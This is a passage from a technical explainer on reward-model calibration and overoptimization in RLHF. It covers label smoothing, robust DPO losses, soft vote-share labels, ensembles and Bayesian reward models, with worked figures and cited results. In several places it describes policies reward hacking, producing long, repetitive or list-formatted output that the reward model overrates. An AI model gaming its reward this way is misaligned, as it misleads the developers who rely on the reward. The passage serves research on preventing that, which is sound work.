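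Even with the right labels, a single temperature can't separate pairs that people disagree on from pairs they agree on. If a model gives 90% to both kinds, temperature scaling moves both to the same new value.

### When the policy changes the responses

All these measurements use a fixed set of responses, but a policy produces different ones as it trains. Tao and colleagues cite a study by Ovadia and colleagues in which the calibration of popular uncertainty methods, including ensembles and dropout, became much worse when the data changed. *RewardUQ* uses methods of both types but doesn't test them during policy training.

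A calibrated reward model can become overconfident without changing if the responses it compares change. Suppose it gives the higher-scoring response in every pair an 80% chance of being the one people prefer. People always agree when that response is the shorter one, but only 60% of the time when it is the longer one. If the two cases are equally common, the ECE is zero. A policy that learns to write longer answers makes the second case more common, and once the higher-scoring response is always the longer one, the model is overconfident by 20 points.

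Rare errors are harder to notice beforehand. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that leads the reward model to give it the highest score. The model predicts that this response has a 99% chance of beating a typical one, but people would choose it only 10% of the time. This flaw adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the model's average error, and a test set of 1,000 responses would contain about one example. Best-of-n would select a flawed response 9.5% of the time with 100 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000. With 1,000 draws, the model would overstate the chance that people prefer the selected response by an average of 56 percentage points, even if it made no other errors.

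Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy limits this growth. If no response becomes more than k times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the average per-response error can't grow by more than a factor of k. Rewards between 0 and 1 impose such a limit. With β at 0.5, it would keep the error in this example below 0.7 points, but with β at 0.1 it is too loose to rule out any possible error.

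Two early studies followed reward models' predictions while the policy changed. Stiennon and colleagues in effect repeated a calibration test on increasingly optimized summarizers, and the reward model's calibration got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Early in training, both models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the model that the policy had not trained against gave lower scores than the other, although both models' training data came from the same source.

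This second test needs no new human judgments, but it can miss errors that both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers. People have to compare responses from the current policy to find those errors. Bai and colleagues also collected such comparisons and retrained their reward models and policies on fresh data about once a week.

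## What does label smoothing do to a reward model?

Label smoothing lowers a reward model's confidence during training, whereas temperature scaling lowers it afterward. Smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the recorded winner with something like 0.95. Developers usually present it as a defense against wrong labels, and they often confuse it with two other losses that serve the same purpose but widen reward gaps instead of narrowing them.

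### Three losses for wrong labels

Here d is the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's score, and ε is the flip rate, the chance that a label marks the wrong response as the winner.

The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The loss on one pair becomes

loss = −log(0.05 + 0.9 · σ(d))

This loss caps the predicted probability at 95%, but the best score gap for a pair with a single label is still infinite. It also limits the loss from a label that contradicts the scores. If the model prefers the response labeled worse by 6.9 points, the ordinary loss is 6.9, while this one is 3.0, its maximum.

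Label smoothing mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(d) − ε · log σ(−d)

Its derivative with respect to the gap is σ(d) − (1 − ε), which is zero when the predicted probability equals 1 − ε. The best gap is therefore finite:

d = log((1 − ε) / ε)

This is 2.94 when ε is 5% and 2.20 when it is 10%. If the gap is already wider than that, training narrows it.

In 2023 Eric Mitchell, who had helped develop DPO, applied this loss to the policy's implicit reward and called the result conservative DPO. The policy can still move far from the reference policy even though the target gap is finite, because DPO divides the gap by β. With ε at 10% and β at 0.1, the target shifts the log odds by 22, multiplying the odds of the winner by about 3.5 billion. IPO's target at the same β multiplies them by 148. The two targets are equal only if ε is about 38%.

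Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

loss = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(d) + ε · log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose annotators judge the same pair ten times and one of the ten labels is flipped. Call the ordinary loss for the correct label L and the loss for the wrong label M. With ε at 10%, the robust loss is 1.125L − 0.125M for each correct label and 1.125M − 0.125L for the flipped one. The ten losses add up to 10L, the same as the ordinary loss for ten correct labels. On average, the robust loss therefore restores the gap that clean labels would produce.

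The table gives the best gap for a pair with many labels when ε is 5%. The random-answer loss and the robust loss share a column because they have the same optimum.

| Share of labels for A | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Random-answer or robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 | infinite |
| 100% | infinite | 2.94 | infinite |

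Smoothing multiplies the predicted probability's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, and the other two losses divide it by 1 − 2ε. If 80% of labels favor A and ε is 0.05, a reward model trained with smoothing predicts 77%, and one trained with either of the other losses predicts 83%.

Whether to widen or shrink the reward gap between A and B depends on why some annotators chose B. If they chose it by mistake, the recorded share understates how many people prefer A, so a correction should widen the gap. Smoothing instead shrinks a gap that the mistakes have already shrunk. If those annotators actually preferred B, the recorded 80% for A was accurate, and either adjustment makes the reward model less accurate. We can't tell which happened from the labels alone, because an 80/20 split fits both a real split with no mistakes and a unanimous preference for A with a 20% flip rate.

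### How hard each label pushes

Two losses with the same optimum can still behave differently in training. This table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap toward the recorded winner, again with ε at 5%.

| σ(d) before the update | Ordinary loss | Random-answer loss | Smoothing | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

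Once the model has learned the general pattern, a mislabeled pair will probably fall in the top row. Only the random-answer loss removes most of such a label's effect. Smoothing reduces the push by about 5%, so a wrong label still changes the scores substantially. In the three-armed example, where arm 3 beat arm 1 once by luck, smoothing with ε at 10% would reduce the gap from infinity to 2.2, but arm 3 would still rank first. Iterative data smoothing can avoid this mistake.

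When the model already ranks a pair with near-certainty, smoothing pulls the two scores back together, as the bottom row shows. This sets the size of the gap, which ordinary training leaves almost undetermined. As the gap grows from 3.9 to 9.2, the ordinary loss barely changes, but the smoothed loss rises by 0.51 with ε at 10%, so the random seed has much less influence on the final gap.

The robust loss has the opposite effect. Its push never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.056 here, so on a pair with one label the loss falls without limit. The thousand gradient steps that take the gap to 6.9 under the ordinary loss would take it past 55 under this one. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the scores are bounded. They also show that removing the bias while matching the guarantee for clean labels takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is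 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

### Chains of comparisons

The smoothing formula limits the gap for a pair only if nothing else affects the two scores. Suppose the data contain three comparisons, in which B beat A, C beat B and D beat C. With ε at 10%, the loss is lowest when each gap is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. But the gaps add up, so D scores 6.6 points more than A, which implies that people would prefer D to A 99.9% of the time.

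The model can still exceed the 90% limit when the data includes a direct comparison of D and A. If D wins that comparison too, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is about 1.46 between neighboring responses and about 4.4 between D and A. The model then gives D a 98.8% chance of beating A, although no label had a target above 90%.

Real preference data rarely contain such chains of identical responses, but features of the text can link pairs in the same way. Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 and 200 words, 200 and 300 words, and 300 and 400 words, and the longer one always won. If a reward model learns a steady bonus for length and extends it past 400 words, it will score a 1,000-word answer almost 20 points above a 100-word one. No annotator compared answers that long, but a policy can easily write them. Smoothing shrinks the bonus for each extra 100 words but doesn't set a length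 at which the bonus stops.

### Smoothing on clear and unclear pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tested label smoothing on different kinds of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair and called this average the strength of the preference. For example, when a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal scored an average of 9.2 points higher than an answer that gave one.

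For about a quarter of the training pairs the average was negative, so on average the models scored the response labeled worse above the other, even after training on that label. As a check, GPT-4 judged pairs from the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

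Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. On the strongest tenth, the training loss dropped quickly toward zero while the validation loss rose. They think the model picked up superficial patterns that were enough to rank such easy pairs. Smoothing kept the training loss from falling to near zero and clearly improved validation accuracy. It worked best with a margin, an amount by which the winner's score had to exceed the loser's. On a tenth of the data with gaps near zero, smoothing had almost no effect.

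This result is what we would expect from the pushes in the table above. Smoothing only makes each update slightly smaller when the gap is near zero, but it reverses the update when the gap is large. It seems to have helped by limiting overfitting, as weight decay does, rather than by correcting wrong labels, since GPT-4 almost always confirmed the labels of the strongest pairs.

Smoothing reduced the harm from the weakest tenth of pairs, where most labels were probably wrong, but so did reversing those labels. The paper recommends both methods for noisy data, provided the developer can identify the noisy pairs accurately.

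### Smoothing under deliberate label errors

Researchers can compare the three losses directly by flipping some labels on purpose, because they know the correct labels. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, continue the openings of film reviews, aiming for a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which had a maximum of 1. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, with 40% of the labels flipped at random.

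| Loss | DPO, 200 steps | DPO, 400 steps | DPO, 1,000 steps | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, flipped labels | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothing | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Smoothing recovered less than half of the lost reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for training the policy against a separate reward model. With DPO, it did slightly worse than no smoothing.

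Smoothing may struggle at such a high flip rate because it shrinks a reward gap that the flipped labels have already reduced. If everyone prefers A and 40% of labels are flipped, A wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, and the ordinary loss gives a reward gap of 0.41. Smoothing with ε at 40% would lower the prediction to 52% and the gap to 0.08, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from. The robust loss recovers the full preference for A.

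This test suits the robust loss because the flips are random, the flip rate is known, and every pair has a clear winner. The robust loss had a smaller lead on human labels from Anthropic's dialogues, where none of these conditions is guaranteed. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each method raised the policy's win rate against the responses annotators chose, relative to the starting model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with GPT-4 as judge, the improvement was 46% for ordinary DPO, 39% for smoothing and 51% for the robust loss. The methods ranked in the same order for GPT-2 Large. But they had picked ε = 10% because it worked best for the robust loss, then used the same value for smoothing.

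The random-answer assumption has had less testing. Christiano and colleagues (2017) listed it among the changes that early experiments had found helpful, but it wasn't one of the components they removed one at a time to test. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice of 10%. They instead estimated the rate from 1,812 human judgments of short routes in a delivery game. Adding a random-answer rate to three models of how people choose left the loss on held-out judgments unchanged to three decimal places.

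That isn't strong evidence against random answers, though. Before the analysis, Knox and colleagues removed 58 of their 143 participants for failing a comprehension test and another 35 for ever preferring a route that ran into a sheep. Preferring a collision is the kind of mistake that the assumption is meant to cover.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

People are unlikely to make mistakes equally often on every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the form of the random-answer loss but give each pair its own flip rate:

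loss = −log[(1 − ε(pair)) · σ(d) + ε(pair) · (1 − σ(d))]

A small logistic regression predicts ε(pair), the probability that a pair's label is flipped, from features such as the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and the current reward gap. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. A pair with a predicted flip rate of 50% has no influence on the policy, and above 50% the label counts as evidence that the recorded loser is better.

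In the experiments, the features of a pair determined whether its label was flipped. The table shows the trained policy's win rate against the starting model when 40% of labels were flipped. Other language models judged the responses, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Policy and data | Ordinary DPO | Smoothing | Robust loss | Flip rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
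| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 26.9% | 49.1% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

Smoothing helped the small model and made no real difference to the larger ones. The robust loss lost the advantage it had under random flips, and on UltraFeedback the small model trained with it ranked only 47.7% of clean test pairs correctly, worse than guessing. This is to be expected if flips cluster. Where most labels of a certain kind are wrong, the recorded majority is also wrong, so a correction that increases the distance from 50% strengthens the error.

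The large gains from per-pair flip rates were measured under favorable conditions. Xu and colleagues used one logistic model to generate the flips and another to correct them. They made the task harder by giving the second model only the length features, but human mistakes may not follow any such formula. When they trained the small model on UltraFeedback without adding flips, the method ranked test pairs more accurately than ordinary DPO (73% against 68%), but both had a win rate of 67%.

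### Does smoothing reduce overoptimization?

To show that smoothing curbs overoptimization, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical reward models with several values of ε, optimize a policy against each, and track true quality during optimization. The penalty β would have to be tuned separately for each reward model, because smoothing shrinks the reward gaps, which has the same effect as raising β. Otherwise smoothing could appear to help only because the policy had moved less.

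There is little direct evidence of this kind. The film review experiment tracked true reward over 1,000 steps of DPO. Smoothing kept it steady, but at a lower level than ordinary DPO reached by the end. True reward under ordinary DPO dipped and then recovered, so there was no sustained overoptimization for smoothing to prevent.

Wang and colleagues ran PPO without any KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply and fluctuated late in training, but it grew steadily with a reward model that combined label smoothing and a margin. The policy trained with the combined model also did better in GPT-4's evaluation, mainly on harmful prompts. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the model also used a margin and they smoothed only the labels of pairs with negative preference strength. Steady divergence also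 doesn't show that quality kept improving.

Their other results suggest that correcting the labels may have mattered more for stability than limiting the reward model's confidence. Policy training was just as steady when they reversed the suspect labels and left the rest at 1. In a separate comparison, reversing the labels of the weakest tenth brought the reward model's probabilities close to 0 or 1 in about 5,000 steps instead of 10,000.

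A study of synthetic speech includes human ratings, but it also makes the effect of smoothing hard to isolate. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model to sound emotional, using an emotion classifier as the reward. With the ordinary classifier, the policy learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants that scored well but sounded bad. They then retrained the classifier with 10% label smoothing, artificial mixtures of recordings, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to small distortions chosen to mislead it. Twenty listeners rated the resulting speech 3.81 out of 5 for naturalness, up from 3.61, and 3.78 for emotion, up from 3.65. They tested smoothing alone only on the classifier, where it raised accuracy by less than one point on two test sets and by eight on a third. The ratings also cover only the finished policies, so they don't show how quality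 changed during optimization.

There is better evidence that label errors make overoptimization worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% random noise, and tracked the true reward as best-of-n drew more responses. Noisy labels and smaller training sets each made overoptimization worse. A method that undid the effect of the noise on the rankings should therefore help. Smoothing can do so only through what the network learns across pairs, because it never changes which response ranks higher on a pair with many labels.

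### One rate for every pair

The usual objection to smoothing is that it treats a clear error and a matter of taste alike. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "one-size-fits-all" objective. Suppose 99% of people prefer a correct sum to a wrong one, and 60% prefer one poem to another. If a network memorizes a single label for each pair, smoothing with ε = 10% moves both predictions to 90%, which is 9 points too low for the sum and 30 points too high for the poem.

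If the network has instead learned the true shares from similar pairs, smoothing moves the sum from 99% to 89% and the poem from 60% to 58%. In that case it reduces confidence most where confidence was justified and barely changes it where people disagree.

Sun, Wu and their coauthors propose a separate target margin for each pair, smaller where the current reward gap is small. They interpret this as smoothing that adapts to the pair, but the resemblance is only approximate. For any fixed margin, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the best gap is infinite, as it is without smoothing. These methods are easy to mix up, and their paper gives the smoothing formula as the one for robust DPO.

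The main argument for a uniform rate is that it needs no extra annotation. Separate rates require either several votes per pair or a way to guess which labels are wrong, and those guesses can be mistaken. Ten reward models trained on the same data will tend to predict the majority's preferences, so a developer who reverses every label that contradicts their predictions may remove a minority's preferences from the data along with the mistakes. A uniform rate is a single number, and a developer can choose the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs with one vote each.

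A uniform error rate also describes stray clicks well, since hitting the wrong button by accident doesn't depend on the quality of the poems. This supports the random-answer loss, which gives less weight to a label that contradicts strong evidence and lets the gap between the two scores keep growing. Smoothing does neither, and its uniform limit on confidence is easier to justify as an easy way to stop a network from overfitting than as a description of how people make mistakes.

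## Can a reward model learn which pairs deserve less confidence?

Uniform label smoothing lowers confidence on every pair by the same rule. A reward model could be more selective if it could identify the pairs people disagree on and the responses that are unlike anything in its training data. Collecting more votes on each pair helps reveal disagreement, while detecting unfamiliar responses requires estimating how uncertain the model's scores are because of limited training data.

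### Training on vote shares

If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, a developer can train on that share instead of recording a win for A:

loss = −0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log σ(−d)

Here d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.7, which happens when d is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula is the same as for label smoothing, except that ε is now the share of annotators who chose B, so each pair has its own smoothing rate.

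Small panels make these targets unreliable. When 70% of people prefer A, four annotators will all choose A on 24% of pairs, and the best reward gap for those pairs is again infinite.

A developer can also treat each vote as a separate hard label, because the average log loss over the votes equals the loss on the vote share. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested whether the two formats train equally well, using 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. One network trained on the vote shares, while others trained on a single vote per image in each epoch, either drawn at random or taken in turn.

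With all the votes available, the two formats had the same log loss against the full vote shares, 0.51, compared with 0.63 for label smoothing and 0.73 for majority labels. With only five votes per image, individual votes did slightly better (about 0.56 against 0.59). They also did better with 10, 25 and 50 votes, but each setting had only five runs, and no single difference remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

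Drawing one vote per image and keeping it for 50 epochs raised the loss from 0.50 to 0.67. Hard labels therefore seem to do the most harm when the network trains on the same vote repeatedly. Reward models usually train for one epoch, so a developer would have to include all the votes in that epoch instead of rotating them between epochs. The experiment used one image dataset and one type of network, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences between texts.

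### Judges that state a probability

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and a judge can state a probability instead of naming a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to do this with reinforcement learning, using one label per pair. Their Brier reward is

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that a given response wins, and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. If a share q of people prefer that response, the average reward is

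1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Stating the true share therefore earns the highest average reward, even though the judge can't learn that share from any single label. The same is true of the log reward, the log of the probability the judge gave to the actual outcome. This table shows the average rewards when 70% of people prefer A.

| Stated probability for A | Brier reward | Log reward |
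|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 99.9% | 0.70 | −2.07 |

The log reward punishes false certainty much more severely than the Brier reward does. Li and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the log penalty finite, but judges trained with the Brier reward still did better. The researchers suspect that the large penalties made training unstable.

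They also compared two ways to use 50,000 labels. One judge learned by reinforcement from 50,000 pairs with one label each. Another learned by imitation to write the vote share as text, from 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the first judge (trained with the Brier reward) agreed with the majority on 87% of test pairs and the second on 83%. The first judge's probabilities were also closer to the vote shares.

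Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of prompts. But the training methods differed too, and a weakness of imitation is that its loss doesn't treat 0.6 as a smaller mistake than 0.1 when the right answer is 0.7. The result is still encouraging for developers who can afford only one vote per pair.

Temperature scaling gave Gemma a slightly lower calibration error than the Brier reward did (8.3% against 8.8%), but agreement with the majority was only 81%. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Brier reward was better on both measures.

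The votes in these tests came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues prompted to answer as randomly chosen personas. The judges therefore learned from one model's simulation of how people disagree. A separate test on human labels measured agreement with the majority of three experts, not whether the judges' probabilities matched human vote shares.

### A better forecast can make a worse policy

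*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that matching the shares closely can hurt the policy. It proposes a version of DPO in which the share p scales the gap inside the loss:

loss = −log σ((2p − 1) · d)

At p = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At p = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the pair has no effect on training. At p = 0.7 the factor is 0.4, which reduces the initial push on the gap from 0.5 to 0.2.

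Unlike the loss for training on vote shares, this one has no finite best gap when p is above 0.5. Scaling down the gap also makes the model look less certain than it is, so the push to widen the gap fades more slowly. The method is more cautious than ordinary DPO only early in training. For example, if gradient descent adjusts the gap on a 70/30 pair directly, with a step size of 1, the gap is 1.7 after 10 steps, 6.7 after 100 and 12.6 after 1,000. Ordinary DPO, which treats the pair as a clear win, would reach 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9.

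The paper compared three losses on everyday planning tasks, such as going to see a movie. PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, supplied the soft labels and judged the trained policies against GPT-4.

| Training | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25% |
| DPO with hard labels | 66% |
| DPO with the usual soft-label loss | 36% |
| Geometric averaging | 72% |

The usual soft-label loss produced the worst of the three policies, but it predicted which response PaLM 2-L would prefer most accurately on average. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to 62% on pairs that included GPT-4 responses, which were unlike the training pairs.

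The paper's explanation is that an accurate reward gap may be too small to change the policy's most likely response. If the reference policy favors the worse response 10 to 1 and 70% of people prefer the better one, a KL-penalized policy with β at 1 still favors the worse response by about 4 to 1. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, will then tend to produce the worse response. But β is meant to control how much a reward gap changes the policy, and with β at 0.1, the same gap would make the better response several hundred times as likely as the worse one. The explanation therefore doesn't show that soft labels are the wrong target for a separate reward model.

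Geometric averaging also fails to correct wrongly learned reward gaps on evenly split pairs. If the model has learned a gap of 3 between two equally popular responses, training on vote shares pulls the gap back toward zero, while geometric averaging leaves it unchanged. The paper says its method reduces overoptimization, but the evidence is that reward gaps and response likelihoods changed less during training. It didn't track the policy's true quality as the gap grew.

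### Several reward functions in place of one

A single score per response can't represent every pattern of disagreement. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these preferences, because scores that put A above B and B above C also put A above C.

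*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* handles such cases with several reward functions, each of which casts a weighted vote for the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, each response's share of the weighted vote matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, three functions with equal weights are enough.

A modest number of functions can approximate the preferences of a large population. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, one per function, the mean squared error of the vote share would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would keep the typical error to 10 percentage points. In practice, nobody observes these preferences in full, and the paper proves that finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for one prompt with known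 vote shares. Its method therefore builds the set one function at a time, training each new function on the disagreement that the earlier ones leave unexplained.

In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function that casts an all-or-nothing vote. That is a weak baseline, because an all-or-nothing vote has a squared error of at least 0.09 on a 70/30 pair, whereas an ordinary reward model can match the split with a reward gap of 0.85. The paper doesn't compare its sets with a single model that predicts probabilities.

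The stronger argument for several functions is that a developer can train a separate policy on each, so that people who like short answers and people who like long ones both get what they want. The paper trained no policies, but it had each function rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed.

### A divided pair and a strange response

If people prefer a short answer to a common cooking question over a detailed one by 60 to 40, the right reward gap is 0.4. A model trained on the vote shares for thousands of similar pairs learns to predict that gap.

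Suppose that during training the policy starts to open its answers with the same compliment, repeated fifty times. Nearly everyone would prefer a normal answer, but no annotator has seen such a response. If polite answers usually won in the reward model's training data, it may extend the pattern and give these answers a 99% chance of winning. Vote shares can't correct this because nobody has voted on anything similar. Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models, which learn to predict how votes will spread, have the same limitation.

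A model that accounted for gaps in its training data would lower its confidence here, but only until people had judged a few such responses. It should then become nearly certain that people prefer the normal answer.

An optimized policy tends to produce the second kind of case. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and 1% are unfamiliar to the reward model. Its scoring errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar responses and 3 for unfamiliar ones. Best-of-n sampling then selects an unfamiliar response about 29% of the time with 100 draws and 95% with 1,000. This happens because almost all of the largest overestimates are for unfamiliar responses, even though the errors on those responses average zero.

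Subtracting a multiple of the error's standard deviation from each score counteracts this. With 1,000 draws, subtracting one standard deviation lowers the share of selections that are unfamiliar from 95% to 57%, and subtracting two lowers it to 13%. This calculation assumes that the developer knows how large the errors are, but in practice the model has to estimate their size.

### Turning disagreement between models into a penalty

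The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds. Their scores tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data don't. The table shows made-up scores from five models and three ways to combine them.

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
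| Strange answer | 8, 1, 5, −2, 3 | 3.0 | −2 | 0.7 |

The strange answer still has the higher average score, but the normal one scores higher if we take the lowest score across the models or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Both methods require the models to share a zero point, so *RewardUQ* centers their scores.

Unlike disagreement within an ensemble of this kind, disagreement within a pairwise calibrated set is supposed to reflect differences between people. A developer who subtracted the calibrated set's variance from the reward would steer the policy away from controversial responses, including those for which the reward model predicts people's preferences accurately.

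In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested all three combinations in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used Gao and colleagues' design but also flipped 25% of the training labels. With best-of-n, the two cautious combinations nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved true quality by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, both reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering quality.

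This method works well when labels are flipped at random. Each model fits the wrong labels somewhat differently, so many of the resulting errors show up as differences between the models.

### Errors that every model shares

Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data gave quite different scores to the responses of a policy trained against one of them. Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning seed. But policies still learned to produce responses that every member overrated, such as answers formatted as lists in one task.

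Adding members doesn't solve this, because averaging reduces only the errors they don't share. Each model's scoring error has a part common to all members and a part of its own. If the two parts have equal variance, averaging five models lowers the total error variance by 40%, and no number of models can lower it by more than 50%. The differences between members reveal only their individual errors. A penalty on those differences can discourage responses with large individual errors, but the policy can still gain from responses with large shared errors, where the ensemble looks confident.

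Reward models in an ensemble share errors because they learn from the same labels and often start from the same language model. If annotators preferred lists in the training data, every model in the ensemble can learn to reward lists, even on prompts where a list is unhelpful. Training the models on different data or from different starting models should make such errors easier to see, unless all the annotators had the same bias.

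### Learning how much evidence there is

Bayesian reward models try to represent uncertainty within one model, which takes less compute than training several. The in-context reward model of Hong and colleagues, published in 2026, is given a few example comparisons before it scores a response. It outputs a utility, which works like an ordinary score, and a measure of how much evidence the model has.

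For a pair of responses, the outputs define a beta distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values of the preference probability. The difference in utilities determines its mean, and the evidence outputs determine its concentration, τ, which controls how tightly the belief clusters around that mean. With a mean of 50%, a τ of 2 makes every probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible, which represents ignorance about the preference. A τ of 200 puts nearly all the belief between 43% and 57%, which represents strong evidence that preferences are split about evenly.

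The format can therefore separate disagreement from ignorance, but the training loss doesn't teach the model to do so. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single pair with one label, the loss is lowest at

τ = 2 + N/λ

where N is the number of example comparisons and λ is the weight of the pull toward a uniform distribution. With N at 8 and λ at 0.1, the best τ is 82 for every training pair, however common or rare such pairs are. Working through the same loss with conflicting labels also gives 82, while the best mean follows the vote share. So the evidence output learns how many examples the model has read, and nothing in the loss makes it fall for an unfamiliar response.

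The best probability for a pair with one label also rises, from 91.7% with one example to 98.8% with eight. Extra examples relax the limit even if they are unrelated to the response.

For policy training, Hong and colleagues multiply the utility by the evidence term, a formula they describe as a heuristic. This penalizes low evidence only when the utility is positive. A response with a utility of −2 gets a reward of −4 if the evidence term is 2, but −1 if it is 0.5, so a bad response scores better when there is less evidence about it.

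The method makes reward models easier to steer. When Hong and colleagues reversed some of the examples, the model followed the reversed preference on a similar share of test pairs. With 64 examples, the two shares differed by an average of 7.6 points. In a separate comparison, removing the pull toward the uniform distribution raised this difference from 10 to 25 points. A small policy trained on math problems with the in-context model reached 53.8% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 51.4% for one trained with a conventional reward model. That experiment didn't test for overoptimization.

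### Fewer features to exploit

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests overoptimization. Its reward model describes each response with 1,024 non-negative features and multiplies each feature by a weight that is the same for all responses. During training, the model draws both features and weights from learned distributions, and a penalty pushes most of them toward zero. This is meant to discard features, such as length, that correlate with the preferred response only by coincidence.

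Duan and colleagues sampled up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. As the number of samples grew, the standard reward model's own scores rose the most, but the responses it selected scored worst on the separate model, while the Bayesian model's selections scored best. The tested models and the separate model were trained on data from the same collection, so the test could miss errors they share.

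With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method also did better than the simpler remedies on new pairs:

| Reward model | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| Average of three models | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because Duan and colleagues trained their model at five times the learning rate of the others. But their method adds less than 2% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

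The improvement probably has little to do with better estimates of uncertainty, because the method doesn't subtract anything for uncertainty and best-of-n responds only to changes in the ranking. A more likely cause is that the model relies less on misleading features. On a set of hard pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Removing a bias can correct an error that every member of an ensemble would share, but it doesn't help the developer notice when the policy finds a new error.

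## Does bounding the reward during policy training curb overoptimization?

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and adjust only how its scores turn into rewards for the policy. Developers usually give little or no extra reward for very high scores, since those are the most likely to reflect the reward model's errors.

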